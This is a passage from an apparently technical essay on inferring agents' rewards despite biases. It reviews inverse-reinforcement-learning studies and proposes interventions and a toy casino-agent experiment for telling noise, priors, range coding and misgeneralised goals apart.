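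In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) compared inferred rewards with known true rewards. They simulated twelve kinds of demonstrator moving around a 14 × 14 grid, including optimal, short-sighted, overconfident and easily tempted ones, each with and without random noise. The planner was a neural network, and they varied its training data. They scored each inferred reward by the fraction of the maximum true reward that an optimal agent would collect by pursuing the inferred one.

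| How the network got its model of the demonstrator | True reward collected, average | Moves predicted correctly, optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed it was optimal | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assumed it was optimal with noise | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Started from an optimal model, then learned | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learned from scratch, without known rewards | 2.6% | 72.4% |

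The last row is what one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. When nothing connected the planner to a sensible reward, the network predicted moves best but recovered almost none of the reward. A detection method could therefore predict an agent's behaviour well and still be completely wrong about its values.

Much of the gain from learning came from modelling the noise correctly. Assuming that the demonstrator was optimal worked about as well as learning for most demonstrators without noise, but it collected only 8.5% for one whose only fault was noise. Learning a bias helped most clearly with noisy, easily tempted demonstrators. For those that failed to foresee temptation, training on known rewards collected 98.5%, compared with 77.3% for assuming that the demonstrator was optimal apart from noise. The neural network also introduced errors. For the optimal demonstrator,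 an exact planner collected 98.1%, while the network trained on known rewards collected 86.9%.

Chan and colleagues tested whether biases make inference harder even when the observer has the right model of them. In small random environments, every type of bias they tried except one based on prospect theory could make inference more accurate than perfect rationality did, given the right strength and enough data. For example, a rational agent always takes option A over B whether A is better by 1 or by 5, so an observer can't tell the size of the gap from its choices. An agent with noisy choices might take A 73% of the time when the gap is 1 and 99% of the time when it is 5.

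In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a driver that planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all of them, so an observer could learn almost nothing about which reward it had. A driver that planned three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake, but only if its reward put a high weight on speed, so an observer could infer that weight from the mistake.

When Chan and colleagues treated a biased agent as rational with noise, the inferred reward could be less accurate than a guess made without observing the agent at all. Knowing the type of bias was often enough, even without its exact strength. But *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 result that when actions vary continuously, even a tiny error in the model of behaviour can produce an enormous error in the inferred reward. An approximate model may therefore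 be adequate in small problems but fail in larger ones.

Schwarzer and colleagues train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples with known rewards, which avoids modelling the planner. The network came close to the best possible score on Shah and colleagues' benchmark. In simulated robot tasks, it inferred rewards about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed. However, the method requires the behaviour in training and in use to come from the same distribution. Goal misgeneralisation becomes visible when that condition fails, so good performance on familiar agents wouldn't show that the method can detect misgeneralisation.

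*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes how to estimate both the utility of an agent with limited attention and how much utility the agent gives up to gather information. The method suits agents like the snack-choosing network, for which the true amount given up is on record, though nobody seems to have applied it to them.

Evans, Shah and Chan and their colleagues all wrote the biases into their simulated agents by hand. No published study appears to have used agents whose human-like biases emerged in training to test methods for detecting misgeneralised values. The main reason for proposing this is that such agents would be a harder test than agents with hand-written biases. A hand-written bias often belongs to the same family of formulas that the method searches, whereas the errors of a small trained network depend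 on its past questions in ways that no one specified.

### Interventions that separate the causes

The causes of bias respond differently to changes in the agent or its task, so an investigator can learn more by making these changes than by just observing the agent. The table shows what should happen to an error under each change.

| Cause of the error | More evidence about the present task | Less noise, cheaper computation or more capacity | Retraining on different tasks | Moving options between settings |
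|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong prior | Shrinks | Little change | Changes to fit the new tasks | No particular effect |
| Noise or limited capacity | Mostly stays | Shrinks | Changes to fit the new tasks | No particular effect |
| Unequal learning rates | Stays | May shrink if the rates made up for noise | Changes if training set the rates | May appear beside options with stated payoffs |
| Rewards coded relative to the setting | Stays | May become more consistent | Shrinks if settings mix often enough | Appears |
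| Wrong goal, as in CoinRun | Stays | Stays | Shrinks if training separates the two goals | Appears if the move separates the two goals |

To test these predictions, the investigator has to show an agent the results of any lever it never tries. Even then, a frozen network may not use evidence that it learned to ignore in training, as with the networks that drop a pattern after every error. Repeated noisy readings of the same number belong in the column for easier computation, because they reduce noise without revealing anything new about the world.

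Testing the effect of reducing noise also usually requires training a new copy of the agent on the same tasks. A frozen policy that relies on comparing options will keep comparing them after the noise is removed, so an investigator might wrongly conclude that noise did not contribute to this behaviour.

### Testing an agent that codes reward by range

Suppose an investigator doesn't know how the casino player values its machines. The player learned in each casino separately, and in a transfer test it takes the poor 75% machine over the rich 25% machine. The investigator considers four kinds of agent that might do this. One codes rewards by range, and another counts wins and ignores the size of the prizes. The other two value money, but one chooses noisily and the other expects every prize to be 1 because all its training prizes were.

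The investigator first lets the player spend longer in each casino. An agent that expected prizes of 1 should correct itself after winning 10 a few times. The other agents have no reason to change.

Next, the investigator reduces the noise in the agent's choices without changing its stored values. Let the chance of taking the poor machine be $1/(1+e^{-\Delta/\sigma})$, where $\Delta$ is its stored value minus the rich machine's and $\sigma$ is the noise. A range-coded agent stores 0.75 for the poor machine and 0.25 for the rich one, so reducing $\sigma$ from 0.5 to 0.1 raises its rate of wrong choices from 73% to 99%. If an agent instead stores the true averages of 0.75 and 2.5, noise in the choice cannot push its error rate above half, and reducing $\sigma$ from 5 to 1 lowers that rate from 41% to 15%.

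Range coding and counting wins still predict the same choices. To separate them, the investigator trains a fresh copy of the agent, this time pairing the poor 75% machine with a new one that pays 10 once in twenty plays. The poor machine's payoffs are unchanged, and it is still the better of the pair. But the range in its casino is now 0 to 10, so its range-coded value falls from 0.75 to 0.075, and an agent that uses range coding should switch to the rich 25% machine in the transfer test.

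| Agent | Transfer test | After more plays in each casino | With less noise | With the new neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codes rewards by range | Poor machine | Poor machine | Poor machine, more often | Rich machine |
| Counts wins | Poor machine | Poor machine | Poor machine, more often | Poor machine |
| Values money, noisy choices | Poor machine sometimes | Poor machine sometimes | Poor machine less often | No change |
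| Values money, expects prizes of 1 | Poor machine at first | Rich machine | Poor machine, more often at first | Poor machine at first |

An agent with a bonus for picking the best option would hardly react to the new neighbour.

Without the new neighbour, a standard IRL method would infer the wrong values. The range-coded agent's choices among the four original machines exactly match those of a noisy but rational agent that values a prize of 10 no more than a prize of 1. The method would therefore fit every choice rate perfectly and infer that the agent doesn't care how much money it wins. An assistant that relied on this inference would be willing to send a client to the poor casino.

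Finally, the investigator can retrain the player on tasks that mix the casinos. With the noisy, bounded values described earlier, range coding earned 0.19 more per play in the poor casino and 1.48 less per choice between these two machines. If the remaining plays are split evenly between the casinos, range coding loses its overall advantage once such choices make up about 6% of the total. Training should then favour a different code, though experiments would have to show whether it finds one. If the preference for the poor machine persists under much heavier mixing, something other than adaptation to separate casinos is probably maintaining it.

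To test a detection method, one team could train twenty agents of each of these four kinds and twenty that choose correctly. Another team would apply the method without knowing which agents were which. Random guessing would classify a fifth of them correctly. False alarms would matter as much as hits, because a method that attributes every mistake to wrong values would be useless. The second team could then try the method on agents from training tasks it had never seen, where the approach of Schwarzer and colleagues has no guarantee.

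### How far the results would carry over

The casino player stores four numbers, and an investigator can test every pair of its options in an afternoon. A large language model might represent the same distinction in many places, or respond differently when the wording changes. A method that fails on the casino player can probably be discarded, but success would be much weaker evidence that the method works on language models, since it might depend on the agent having so few options and only one reward.

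Most of the biases in trained agents also concern beliefs. The insect agent, the taxi network and the small urn network all misjudge what is true, but none has a goal that differs from the intended one. They are useful mainly for measuring how often a test for misgeneralised values raises false alarms. Range coding is the clearest case of a distorted value, but the distortion came from a reasonable way of earning the intended reward. It is a much milder fault than an agent running past the coin. Unequal learning rates are harder to classify because the same number is both the agent's estimate of how often a machine wins and the value it assigns to that machine.

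Several causes can also act in one agent and mask one another's effects. Suppose the prizes are €1 and 10 cents, and an agent gives equal weight to relative and absolute reward, as the average person did in Bavard and colleagues' experiment. It values the rich 25% machine at 0.25 and the poor 75% machine at 0.41, so it picks the wrong one. Now suppose it also learns three times as fast from good surprises as from bad ones. Its estimated win rates rise from 25% to 50% and from 75% to 90%, so the values become 0.50 and 0.495. The transfer test would show almost no preference, and an investigator might conclude that the agent had forgotten which machine was which. Correcting only the learning rates would bring back the preference for the poor machine and make the agent's choices worse. To detect this, an investigator would need to compare four versions of the agent: the original, two with a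 single cause removed, and one with both removed.
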